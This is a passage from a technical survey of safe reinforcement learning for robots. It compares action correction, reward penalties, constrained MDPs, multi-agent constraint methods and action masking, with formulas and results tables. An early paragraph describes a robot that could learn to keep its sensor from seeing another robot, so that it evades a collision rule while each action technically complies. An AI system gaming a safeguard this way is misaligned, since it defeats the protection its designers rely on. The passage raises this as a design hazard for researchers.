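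Recording the proposed action makes the correction part of the environment the agent learns about, so even Q-learning will take it into account. This is useful if the correction lowers the robot's reward and the robot can avoid it by acting sensibly. But a robot with a partial view could also avoid it by controlling what it sees. Its permitted set depends on its observation, and go is permitted whenever the crossing looks free, so the robot might learn to approach from an angle at which its sensor misses the other robot. The rule would then no longer prevent collisions, even though every action complied with it.

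Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues require on-policy algorithms to store the proposed action, because these algorithms assume that the current policy produced the recorded actions. With wait as the default, a record of executed actions shows wait 90 percent of the time, although the policy chose it only 30 percent of the time, and this mismatch distorts the update. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions the current policy did not choose, so they can store either the proposed or the executed action and treat the safeguard as an expert to learn from.

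### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

Projection is usually a differentiable function, so the learning algorithm can calculate how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs. In the environment version, the projection is part of the environment, and the algorithm learns about its effects only from data. In the policy version, the projection is the last layer of the policy network, and the algorithm differentiates through it.

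They prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs. In each, the network receives an observation and proposes an action, the proposal is converted to a permitted action, and that action produces a result. The designs differ only in where they draw the boundary between agent and environment, so two robots with the same network would behave identically. Both designs also allow every permitted behaviour, since a network that should drive at 0.2 metres per second can propose that speed and the projection will leave it unchanged.

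The two designs can still differ in how they learn. Markgraf and colleagues study actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy network (the actor) together with a critic that estimates return. They trace the main difficulty to action aliasing, the loss of learning signal when the correction maps several forbidden actions to the same permitted one. Under a limit of 0.4, proposals of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 all become 0.4, so they earn the same reward and lead to the same next state. With several action dimensions, the same happens to all forbidden actions on a line extending outward from the permitted set, perpendicular to its edge.

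Suppose the best speed is 0.2 and the policy currently proposes 0.7. A deterministic policy outputs a single action, and its algorithm improves it by asking in which direction the critic's estimate rises. In the environment version, the update is

(effect of the network's parameters on the proposal) × (slope of the critic at the proposal)

A perfectly accurate critic gives the same value to every speed above 0.4. Its slope at 0.7 is zero, so the product is zero and the policy stays at 0.7. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

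In the policy version, the critic rates only permitted actions. Its slope at 0.4 correctly indicates that a lower speed would be better, but the update contains an additional factor:

(effect of the parameters on the proposal) × (effect of the proposal on the executed action) × (slope of the critic at the executed action)

Moving the proposal from 0.7 to 0.69 leaves the executed speed at 0.4, so the middle factor is zero and cancels the critic's information. If the robot chooses a steering angle s as well as a speed v, the middle factor is a matrix, known as the Jacobian. For speeds above the limit, P(v, s) = (0.4, s), and the Jacobian is

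| | change in proposed speed | change in proposed steering |
|---|---|---|
| change in executed speed | 0 | 0 |
| change in executed steering | 0 | 1 |

This matrix has rank 1 instead of 2. The robot can still learn to steer but gets no signal about speed. If the steering angle also exceeds a limit, every entry is zero and learning stops in that situation.

The problem is worse in the policy version, because the zeros in the Jacobian come from an exact calculation and remain however accurate the critic is. In the environment version, an inaccurate critic can help. A real critic is a network fitted to limited data, and it tends to smooth over the bend at 0.4, which leaves some slope where a perfect critic would have none.

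The two designs are equivalent for some algorithms. Algorithms such as A2C (advantage actor-critic) update a stochastic policy, which outputs probabilities, using the probability of the proposed action and a critic that rates only states. Neither depends on where the projection is applied, and Markgraf and colleagues prove that every update is therefore identical when the starting parameters are the same. Aliasing still slows learning, because proposals of 0.5 and 1.0 receive the same reward, but random variation may occasionally produce a proposal below 0.4 and reveal that it does better.

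### Penalising the size of the correction

The usual remedy in the environment version is to subtract from the reward an amount that grows with the distance between the proposed action a and the executed action b:

penalty = w ‖a − b‖²

The engineer chooses the weight w. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.09 for a proposal of 0.7 and 0.01 for a proposal of 0.5, so the critic's estimate is no longer flat and the policy moves towards the limit. The penalty supplements the safeguard, which still stops every forbidden action. In principle it does not change the best behaviour, because a policy that proposes only permitted actions is never penalised.

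A penalty in the reward cannot fix the policy version, because the zero in the Jacobian cancels the critic's slope. Researchers instead add the distance directly to the network's loss. This pulls a forbidden proposal to the edge of the permitted set but no further, even if the best action lies inside. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic, which estimates all future penalties from the proposed action and bypasses the projection. In their illustrations, it moved the policy into the interior of the set.

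They tested these variants with A2C and with TD3, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy. The four tasks were balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each variant seven times, and the penalty weights were 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The mean returns for TD3 are below, and values closer to zero are better.

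| Task | Environment version | Environment version, best penalty | Policy version | Policy version, best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the policy version did clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several of its training runs never converged. This fits the theory. With a remedy, it did at least as well as the penalised environment version. The comparison somewhat favours the remedies, because each of their entries is the best of several settings, while the plain versions had one attempt each. The results also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 20 on the navigation task. The policy version took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, mostly to differentiate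 through the projection.

The penalty did not always help the environment version. On the pendulum, the TD3 policy had learned to propose permitted actions without a penalty, and the safeguard almost never intervened in the final tests. With a penalty weight of 2, the mean return fell to −45.5. In the building, penalties cut the number of corrections from about 17 to 3 or fewer, but the return got worse. Fewer corrections therefore do not necessarily mean that the agent does its job better.

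With A2C, the environment and policy versions gave identical results, consistent with the proof. Penalties raised the pendulum return from −177 to −25 at the best weight and also helped with the quadrotor. They hurt performance on the navigation task, where a weight of 1 lowered the return from −19.5 to −50.2 and raised the mean number of corrections from 57 to 100. An obstacle always stands between the start and the goal, so the best route runs along the edge of the permitted set. A stochastic policy that steers towards the edge will often land just outside it and incur the penalty, which may partly explain the worse results.

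All of these tests involve a single agent, so they don't show the effects of aliasing when several robots learn at once and each one's corrections change what the others experience.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested a single agent, a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight slightly too large for its permitted area. The filter therefore had to intervene unless the policy learned to cut the corners. They were particularly interested in chattering, in which the policy repeatedly steers towards a limit and the filter corrects it, making the machine jerk back and forth. Their full method filtered every action during training, penalised the squared size of each correction, and started each episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan.

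A policy trained without any of this, and filtered only in the final test, earned 200 out of a possible 250. With the full method and a penalty weight of 1, the return was 214, and the control inputs changed less than half as fast. A weight of 100 made the flight smoother still, but the return fell to 202. Penalising the squared size of the correction worked better than the other penalties tested, presumably because it reflects how far a proposed action was from the permitted set, not just whether it was outside. Filtering made each training step about five times slower, but the drone needed far fewer steps to learn the task.

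They then flew a real drone with policies trained in a simulator. The full method raised the return by up to 20 percent over a policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty, but by only 1.5 percent over one trained with a penalty for breaking the limits. Most of the improvement in flight therefore seems to come from giving the policy some information about the limits, which a simple penalty can also do. However, the penalty could not protect the drone during training. In the first simulation, the drone broke its limits in 67 percent of training steps under the best such penalty and in 0.22 percent under the full method.

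### Whether correction lowers the reward

The optimality theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* is the strongest argument against some researchers' expectation that a safeguard will limit an agent's performance by restricting exploration. The theorem assumes that the filter is perfect (safe and no stricter than necessary), that every episode starts in a safe state, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment's behaviour does not change over time. If training then comes within some margin ε of the best return possible with the filter in place, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best safe policy's return.

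The reasoning is similar to the proof that the environment and policy versions have equal optimal values. A perfect filter never alters a safe action, so an agent that proposes the best safe behaviour can still carry it out. The theorem holds for any replacement action, even a crude default, because the choice of replacement no longer affects an agent that has learned the best safe behaviour.

This is consistent with the findings on aliasing. The theorem shows that an algorithm which converges in ordinary environments will also converge in the filtered one. But algorithms that train large networks on continuous actions seldom have a convergence guarantee even in ordinary environments, and Markgraf and colleagues remark that they rarely find optimal policies. Aliasing can leave these algorithms stuck far from an optimum, even though the safeguard has not removed it.

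Teams of learning robots also fall outside the theorem. Each robot's environment includes the other robot, whose behaviour changes as it learns. A partial view causes a separate difficulty, because the theorem's policy and filter both use the full state. There is therefore no proof that correcting the actions of the two robots at the crossing leaves their long-run performance unharmed, although nothing in the theory suggests that the loss must be large.

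### Compliance from the first step

The guarantee of compliance does not depend on these assumptions about learning. At each step, the robot executes the proposed action if it is in C(o), and otherwise executes a replacement from C(o). Every executed action is therefore permitted from the start of training, whatever the policy proposes. This requires that C(o) is never empty, that the checker tests membership correctly, and that the replacement reaches the motors in time.

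Errors in the safety check can let forbidden actions through. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* compares two filters for a simulated car that must avoid walls and pillars. One relies on a network's estimate of whether the car is safe. The network made errors, so the car had some collisions during training, though fewer than without a filter. The other simulates the proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allows the action only if the simulated car stops safely. With this filter, the car had no collisions in five training runs on each of two tasks.

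The checker was also the reason the drone broke its limits in 0.22 percent of training steps. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the limits so that the checker could always find a plan, and a soft limit penalises small breaches but allows them. When they trained policies for the real drone, they also set the safety margin to cover most of the model's errors rather than the largest, and 3 to 12 percent of training steps broke the limits.

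At the crossing, the checker only looks up one of two observations in a table, so it is much easier to get right.

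## Penalising forbidden actions in the reward

A penalty relies on the same lookup in C(o) as correction, but only during training and only after the robot has acted. The training software changes the reward to

r_t − p · v_t

where v_t is 1 if the action at step t violated the constraint and 0 otherwise, and p is an amount that the engineer chooses. The learning algorithm itself stays the same. Since nothing blocks a forbidden action, compliance depends on whether p is large enough and on how well the algorithm maximises the new reward.

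### How large the penalty must be

Suppose again that crossing earns 10, turning away is worth 6 and the discount factor is 0.95. For simplicity, suppose also that a robot that drives into an occupied crossing always gets through unharmed, so go is worth 10 − p, where p is the penalty. If the other robot clears the crossing in one step, waiting is worth 9.5, and any penalty above 0.5 makes waiting better than going. If a stream of robots keeps the crossing occupied for ten steps, as may happen on a busy day, waiting is worth 10 × 0.95¹⁰, or 5.99. Turning away is then the best permitted action, and the penalty has to exceed 4 to make it better than going.

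Engineers rarely know such values in advance, but they can make a cruder calculation from only the discount factor γ and the range of the reward. Suppose every reward before penalties lies between Rmin and Rmax, and at least one policy in the class the algorithm searches always complies. Let N be the expected discounted number of violations under the best policy for the penalised reward, where a violation at step t counts as γ^t.

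1. The complying policy never pays a penalty, so its return is at least Rmin / (1 − γ).
2. The best policy's return is at most Rmax / (1 − γ) − pN.
3. The best policy does at least as well as the complying one, so Rmax / (1 − γ) − pN ≥ Rmin / (1 − γ).

Rearranging the last line gives

N ≤ (Rmax − Rmin) / (p(1 − γ))

With a reward range of 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 1000, the bound is 1 / (1000 × 0.01) = 0.1. Doubling the penalty halves the bound, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. Because discounting gives later violations less weight, even a bound of 0.1 does not rule out a violation that is certain to happen at step 230, which counts as only 0.099.

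A different comparison often gives exactly zero. Take any policy and build its corrected version by moving the probability of every forbidden action to a permitted one. If both policies run with the same random draws, they behave identically until the first violation. From that step on, the original policy can collect at most Rmax / (1 − γ) − p, while the corrected one collects at least Rmin / (1 − γ). So if

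p > (Rmax − Rmin) / (1 − γ)

any policy with a chance of violating does worse than its corrected version and cannot be the best. In the numerical example the threshold is 100, so a penalty of 1000 is ten times what this argument needs. The argument also holds for teams and for robots with a partial view, because each robot's corrected policy needs only that robot's own observations.

The stronger result requires the policy class to contain the corrected version of every policy. A lookup table meets this condition, but a small network that responds in nearly the same way to two similar observations may not, in which case only the weaker bound holds.

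### What these results leave out

Both results describe the best policy, so they do not bound violations during training. The simulated drone trained with only a penalty spent most of its training steps outside its limits.

Training also rarely finds the best policy. If it stops at a return ε below the best, the bound on violations grows by ε / p. A larger p also widens the range of returns, so ε may grow with it. With p = 1000 and the other numbers as before, a policy that violates at every step has a return of about −100,000. An error of 1 percent on that scale is about 1,000, which adds one violation to the bound. Raising p to 10,000 does not reduce this addition if the error grows in proportion.

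The assumption that some policy always complies can also fail. Many policy networks end in a softmax, which gives every action a positive probability, including forbidden ones. No such policy complies perfectly, so the expected violations of the most compliant one add to the bound.

Rare observations are probably the most serious gap. Suppose a sensor fault occurs in one shift out of 10,000, and the robot always violates its constraint when the fault occurs. At p = 1000, this lowers the expected return by at most 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from noise when returns run into the tens. If the fault never occurs in training, the robot receives no penalty for the violation and therefore no signal to change its behaviour.

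### Penalising failures instead of actions

An engineer who cannot say which actions are forbidden may still recognise a failure, such as a collision, and penalise it. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that, for any penalty above some finite threshold p*, every optimal controller avoids failure wherever it can and performs as well as any safe controller could. The theorem assumes that the system is deterministic and that failure, once unavoidable, occurs within some fixed number of steps T.

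The delay T matters because the fatal action may come long before the failure. Discounting reduces the penalty's effect on the value of that action, so the threshold grows in proportion to 1 / γ^T. With γ = 0.95, a delay of 20 steps multiplies it by 2.8 and a delay of 100 steps by 169. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. A penalty on the forbidden action has no delay. For instance, in the lane before the crossing, waiting when the crossing is free can trap the robot one step later, and penalising that wait works better than penalising the trap.

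The threshold also depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues computed it for a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the reward was 1 at the target orbit and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. A reward for being near the right height, whatever the speed, raised the required penalty to 111, because the satellite could collect that reward on its way to a crash. Penalising high speed and thruster use raised it to 136, because this reduced the reward for safe behaviour.

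These thresholds come from exact calculations on a grid. With neural networks, changing the policy in one state also changes it in others, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough. They also expect very large penalties to cause poor exploration and numerical problems, so they recommend the smallest penalty that works.

### Budgets and adjustable penalties

A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) avoids choosing p directly. The engineer defines a cost c_t for each step and a budget d, and asks for the policy that

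maximises E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d

If the cost is 1 for each violation, a budget of zero demands strict compliance and a positive budget tolerates some violations on average.

The usual solution is the Lagrangian method. Writing J_R for the expected return and J_C for the expected cost, it replaces the constrained problem with

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is a penalty per unit of cost, and the software adjusts it as training goes on:

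λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a step size. Suppose the budget is 0.1 violations per shift, the robot currently averages 0.6, and η is 2. The update raises λ by 1. If the average later falls to 0.05, the next update lowers λ by 0.1. With a budget of zero, λ can never fall, because the cost is never below the budget.

A robot can stay within such a budget and still break the rule every time in one particular situation. Suppose a robot finds the crossing occupied 1,000 times in a month, and in 10 of these cases it also sees a long queue. Driving in earns 0.5 more reward than the best permitted action in the ordinary cases, and 4 more when there is a queue. If the budget is 10 violations a month, λ will settle between 0.5 and 4. The robot then waits in all 990 ordinary cases and drives in at all 10 queues, because this earns the most reward within the budget. Its compliance rate is 99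 percent, although it violates C(queue) with probability 1. An engineer could set a separate budget for each observation, but a robot with a million possible observations would then need a million multipliers.

A second difficulty with positive budgets is that there may be no penalty that singles out the best policy within the budget. Massiani and colleagues give an example with a single risky action that the agent takes with probability θ. The expected return and expected risk are both 0.1θ, and the limit on risk is 0.01, so the best choice is θ = 0.1. Under a penalty p, the return becomes 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p). The agent then does best to take the action every time if p is below 10, and never to take it if p is above 10. At exactly 10, all values of θ are equally good.

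In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe an ordinary task in which every fixed weighting of rewards can fail. An agent patrols two regions connected by a hub. From the hub it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the hub. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the hub. The solution is to choose between the two available moves by coin toss at every step, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

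Suppose rewards replace the two requirements, so that the agent earns 1 for each step at the hub, λ₁ for each step in the first region and λ₂ for each step in the second. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the hub at every second step and spends only half its time in the two regions instead of the required two thirds. If a weight exceeds 1, the agent moves to the region with the larger weight and stays there. If both weights equal 1, every behaviour earns the same, so the reward gives no guidance.

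Adjusting the weights during training doesn't produce a good policy either. As the agent neglects a region, that region's multiplier rises until the agent moves there, and then the other region falls behind. The agent meets both requirements when averaged over time, but whenever training stops, the resulting policy fails at least one of them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore make the multipliers part of the agent's input and keep updating them after deployment to track how far each requirement has fallen behind. They prove that the agent then meets every requirement in the long-run average with probability one, and that its reward is close to the best possible.

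Other methods include the agent's total cost so far in its state, so a robot allowed ten violations a month can detect when it has used them up. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) does this and penalises the agent when it violates the cost constraint. The designer must still choose the size of the penalty. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method whose infinite penalty aims to keep the agent within its budget with probability one. The paper uses a bounded penalty instead so that it can prove limits on lost reward and on violations during learning.

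The constrained MDP is useful mainly when the rule allows exceptions. A strict permitted set does not need it. Massiani and colleagues point out that a problem with zero tolerated risk is an ordinary learning problem restricted to the safe states, and that it has a deterministic optimal policy.

### Who pays in a team

The agents in a Dec-POMDP share one reward, so a penalty p for one agent's violation lowers the reward for all of them. Suppose robot A drives into an occupied crossing while robot B correctly waits at another one. Both robots learn from the reduced reward, and the update makes B less likely to wait. If A's violations are independent of B's actions, the effect on B averages out over many episodes, but it still adds noise to B's updates, and each extra robot adds more noise.

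A simple remedy for per-agent constraints is to identify in software which robot left its permitted set and subtract p from that robot's learning signal alone. This is fair because every robot always has at least one permitted action.

The right penalty also changes as the other robots learn. Early in training, when few robots reach the crossing, a penalty of 1 is enough to make waiting worthwhile. Once the fleet has learned to deliver quickly, the crossing is often busy for ten steps at a time, and the required penalty rises to 4. A Lagrangian method would raise λ, but only after the violations have begun. The general threshold from above is sufficient whatever the other robots do, but with rewards between 0 and 10 it is 10 / 0.05 = 200, fifty times the penalty required at the busy crossing.

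*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) introduced two methods that researchers still use as baselines. MAPPO-Lagrangian builds on MAPPO, a common algorithm that changes each agent's policy in small, clipped steps using a centralised critic. It estimates how much each action improves the return and how much it raises the cost, subtracts λ times the second estimate from the first, and updates the policy with the result. MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation) does not carry a multiplier over from one update to the next. It updates the agents one after another, accounting for the changes already made to earlier agents. For each agent, it looks for the small policy change that most improves the reward while keeping the estimated cost within budget. If no such change exists, the agent takes a step that only reduces cost.

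In theory, MACPO improves the reward and satisfies the constraints at every iteration. Practical versions lose this guarantee because they estimate costs from samples, use linear approximations and search only a limited number of step sizes (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026, *SafeDiSTL*). *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that MAPPO-Lagrangian needs less computing time than MACPO on most of the difficult tasks, but does not guarantee that hard constraints are met either.

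MAP3O is the multi-agent form of a method from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Its loss function includes the term

κ · max(0, estimated cost − budget)

which disappears as soon as the policy is within budget. Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite κ gives the same solution as the constrained update, provided κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. They also show that the worst-case error from using old data grows in proportion to κ, so a needlessly large penalty makes the updates less reliable. They tested the multi-agent version on a task in which agents move to separate destinations, pay a cost for colliding and cannot see each other's observations.

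Penalising the offender is difficult when a single penalty applies to the whole group. Zheng and colleagues describe three robots that push a shared load towards an obstacle. If all three receive equal penalties, they all change course, their corrections conflict and the load gets stuck. Their method, SafeDiSTL, uses a simulator that makes it possible to calculate how strongly each robot's action affected the violation, and scales each robot's penalty in proportion. For example, if the three influences are 3, 1 and 1 and the group penalty is 1, the robots receive penalties of 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6, which average 1.

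With one obstacle in the way, SafeDiSTL delivered the load without touching the obstacle in 35.6 percent of test episodes, compared with 7.0 percent for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 8.8 percent for plain MAPPO. MACPO never delivered the load and avoided contact in only 9 percent of episodes. With three obstacles, the success rate was 3.5 percent for SafeDiSTL and 2.2 percent for MAPPO-Lagrangian. SafeDiSTL's division of blame among the robots may not explain the whole difference, because the baselines were penalised for contact at every step, while SafeDiSTL was penalised only for contact worse than any before it. The method measures how strongly a robot influenced the violation but not in which direction, so a robot that pulls the load away from the obstacle can receive as much blame as one that pushes it closer.

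### The duality gap

The engineer wants the best policy that stays within budget. The Lagrangian method solves a slightly different problem, which is to find the multiplier that makes the best unconstrained value of L as low as possible. The duality gap is the difference between this value of L and the value of the best policy within budget. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is zero for a single agent whose policy can be any probability distribution over actions.

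*On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) proves that teams can have a duality gap even when every agent sees the full state, because the agents draw their actions separately. For example, suppose two robots meet at a free crossing, and the team earns 1 if exactly one of them goes and 0 otherwise. Each robot may wait in at most half of these meetings.

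If the robots could toss a shared coin to decide who goes, they would earn 1 every time and each would wait half the time. If they toss separate coins, they both go in a quarter of the meetings and both wait in another quarter, so they earn 0.5 on average. No other pair of separate policies within the budgets does better. The Lagrangian method replaces the budgets with a penalty λ for each wait. If both robots have the same penalty and it is below 1, L is highest when one robot always goes and the other always waits. Its value is then 1, so the gap between L and the best reward within the budgets is 0.5. In training, the robot that always waits exceeds its budget, its multiplier rises, and the two robots eventually swap roles without ever reaching policies that meet both budgets.

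Chen and colleagues construct an example with a gap of 3/4. Their bound on the violations of a Lagrangian method has one part that shrinks with more training and another, equal to twice the gap, that does not. They propose an alternative algorithm without multipliers, which works on a badly violated constraint when there is one and on the reward otherwise. Its own error term depends on how far the effects of the agents' actions can be added up separately. In one of their examples only the new algorithm finds a policy within the limits, and in another only the Lagrangian method does.

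*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion, proving that the gap is zero for teams with partial views. The proof uses a theorem that requires the set of policies to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies is also a policy. The two results probably rest on different assumptions about what a team may mix. At the crossing, a shared random signal, such as the last digit of a synchronised clock, would let the robots mix their joint behaviour and close the gap.

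Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, pursue a less ambitious goal: a Nash policy, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Their algorithm solves a constrained MDP for each agent, makes the change that brings the largest improvement, and repeats. It converges to a Nash policy and explores safely while learning, but that policy may be far from the best the team could achieve together.

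Giving each agent a strict set of permitted actions avoids the gap. When the penalty exceeds the threshold derived earlier, every optimal team policy complies, so the penalised and constrained problems have the same solution. The gap becomes a concern when the engineer tolerates some violations or limits a quantity that depends on several robots at once.

### Keeping agents from standing still

A penalty can also make agents too cautious. Waiting is always permitted at an occupied crossing, so a robot that has received a few large penalties may learn to wait everywhere and deliver nothing. In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) observed this in tasks where agents had to reach a target or catch an opponent without colliding. Agents trained with a standard Lagrangian method explored little early in training, stood still to avoid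 collisions and failed the task. In another task with a very tight limit, the multipliers kept growing because the agents never met the limit.

E2C, the method of Aydeniz and colleagues, adds a bonus for unfamiliar observations to MAPPO-Lagrangian. In the simpler tasks, the bonus is 1 divided by the number of times the agent has made a similar observation in the episode, so it is 0.25 the fourth time. Methods more commonly encourage exploration by rewarding randomness in the agent's choice of actions, but Aydeniz and colleagues found that this did harm under strict limits, presumably because random actions cause violations.

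They tested E2C in six domains with ten training runs per method. Teams of six to ten simulated rovers earned about as much reward as with unconstrained MAPPO, while collision costs fell by half. They also compared a separate limit for each agent with one limit for the team. The team limit did better with more rovers but made no clear difference in the less predictable tasks with an opponent. A short conference version, *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (2025), likewise reports up to 50 percent fewer unsafe behaviours. Halving collisions is an improvement, but it is still far from the zero violations that a permitted set requires.

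Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, attribute many violations to poor coordination and add warnings between agents to a Lagrangian method. Each agent has a network that predicts whether its cost will exceed a small threshold within the next few steps. If the predicted risk is high enough, the agent posts a message on a shared blackboard. The message summarises the agent's state, its intention and whether it will yield. The other agents read up to three messages before they act. A small penalty for each message and an adjustable risk threshold keep the messages rare.

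The table compares Co2PO with MAPPO-Lagrangian on four simulated locomotion tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode.

| | Co2PO | MAPPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Best return within budget, mean over tasks | 1709 | 1593 |
| Final cost, mean over tasks | 12.30 | 1.54 |
| Highest cost in any evaluation, by task | 126 to 154 | 3 to 4 |
| Evaluation episodes over budget, by task | 29 to 45% | 0% |

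Co2PO earned about 7 percent more, apparently because of the messages. Without the blackboard, its return on two of the tasks fell to 1907 and 1365, almost the same as MAPPO-Lagrangian's 1904 and 1374. But it also went through a long period of violations, with costs that peaked at five times the budget or more. Patel and Truong accept these early violations in return for faster learning and acknowledge that some real systems could not tolerate them. On two harder navigation tasks, none of the five methods they compared met the budget by the end of training.

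### Where a penalty is the better choice

The deployed robot needs only its policy, without a checker, a list of permitted actions or an optimisation that has to finish fifty times a second. If training has gone well, the policy follows the constraints on its own, which correction alone may not teach it to do.

Penalties also work better in practice than the theory might suggest. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of single-agent safety tasks in which penalty methods outperformed constrained policy optimisation, the method MACPO is based on, and found useful controllers that satisfied the constraints.

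The strongest reason to use a penalty is that a rule has legitimate exceptions. Suppose a forklift is about to hit a waiting robot from behind, which would reduce the reward by 50, and the robot can escape only by driving into an occupied crossing. A safeguard would hold the robot in place. With a penalty of 20, the robot enters the crossing to escape the forklift but waits in ordinary traffic, where entering would gain it at most 4. With a penalty of 100, it stays and is hit. An engineer who wants to allow the exception therefore has to set the penalty between 4 and 50, and cannot make it very large to be safe.

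## Sampling only from the permitted actions

Besides giving forbidden actions probability zero, restricted sampling divides each permitted action's probability by the total permitted probability, so that the results add up to one:

π′(a | o) = π(a | o) / (sum of π(b | o) over all b in C(o)) if a is in C(o), and 0 otherwise

At an occupied crossing, the policy gives wait a probability of 0.3 and turn a probability of 0.1. The robot therefore waits with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 and turns away with probability 0.25. Correction gave 0.9 and 0.1 with wait as the default, and 0.6 and 0.4 with a random permitted action. Of the three methods, only restricted sampling keeps the policy's three-to-one ratio of waiting to turning. Sampling repeatedly from the original policy until a permitted action comes up gives the same probabilities.

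As with correction, every executed action complies from the first step of training, provided that C(o) is correct and never empty. But the software must compute the whole permitted set before the robot acts, whereas correction can work with only a check on the proposed action and a default action. Krasowski and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn properly if the software can verify only one or a few actions in time, because the agent then has too few actions to explore. The proposed and executed actions are now the same, so the engineer doesn't have to decide which to record.

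### How the mask enters the network

A policy network usually produces a score for each action, called a logit, and the softmax at its end turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | o) = e^(z_a) / (sum of e^(z_b) over all actions b)

Softmax turns scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 for go, wait and turn into probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because the exponentials of the scores are about 6, 3 and 1. To forbid go, the software replaces its score with minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so softmax gives go zero probability and renormalises the other two without a separate step.

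Many programs use a large negative number such as −10⁸ instead of minus infinity, and the resulting probability is still effectively zero. If a permitted set is empty by mistake, minus infinity makes the software divide zero by zero, which produces a visible error. −10⁸ instead gives all three actions equal scores, so the robot picks a forbidden action at random without raising an error.

The mask also changes what the robot learns. Policy-gradient algorithms multiply the derivative of log π′(a | o) by the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. For a permitted action a,

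log π′(a | o) = z_a − log(sum of e^(z_b) over all b in C(o))

The derivative with respect to z_a is 1 − π′(a | o), and for any other permitted action c it is −π′(c | o). The score of a forbidden action doesn't appear in the formula, so its derivative is zero. If the robot at the occupied crossing draws wait, the derivatives are as follows.

| Derivative with respect to the score of | go | wait | turn |
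|---|---|---|---|
| With the mask | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Without the mask | −0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that the gradient computed with the mask is the true policy gradient of the masked policy π′. The mask either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so standard policy gradient theory applies.

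A zero derivative also means that the robot gets no signal that go is a bad idea here. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), which uses masks to assign factory jobs to machines, notes that training lowers the score of a permitted action that turns out badly, but not the score of a forbidden one. If waiting goes badly a few times, the hidden score of go can end up even further above the score of waiting.

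The derivative is zero only for the score at that one observation. A network uses the same weights for all observations, so when the robot learns to go at a free crossing, its score for go at an occupied crossing may well rise too. This rise doesn't affect the robot's behaviour while the mask is in place.

### Leaving the mask out of the update

A common programming error, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking, is to draw actions with the mask but compute the update without it. The update then uses the bottom row of the table, and each time the agent draws "wait", the score of "go" also changes.

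This is less harmful on average than it looks. The two versions of log π differ by the logarithm of the total probability of the permitted actions, which is the same for every permitted action. Exact advantages average to zero over the robot's draws from those actions, so the difference would cancel. In practice, advantages are noisy estimates, so the difference adds noise to every update.

Leaving out the mask also causes problems for algorithms that limit how fast the policy may change. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the single-agent algorithm behind MAPPO, compares each action's new probability with its old one and typically stops rewarding changes once the ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose an update lowers the probability of go from 0.6 to 0.1, and raises wait from 0.3 to 0.675 and turn from 0.1 to 0.225. The robot behaves as before when the mask is applied, but the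 ratio for wait computed without the mask is 2.25, so PPO treats the update as a drastic change.

Mixing masked and unmasked probabilities is worse. If the record holds the masked probability of 0.75 and the update computes the unmasked 0.3, the ratio is 0.4 before any learning. PPO then learns nothing from permitted actions that did worse than expected, because their ratio is already below the clipping range. Storing the mask with every record and applying it again in the update prevents both errors.

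Algorithms that learn values have their own version of the problem. Q-learning estimates the value of an action from the reward plus the highest value available at the next observation. Krasowski and colleagues restrict that maximum to permitted actions, so the target becomes

r + γ · (highest Q(o′, a′) over all a′ in C(o′))

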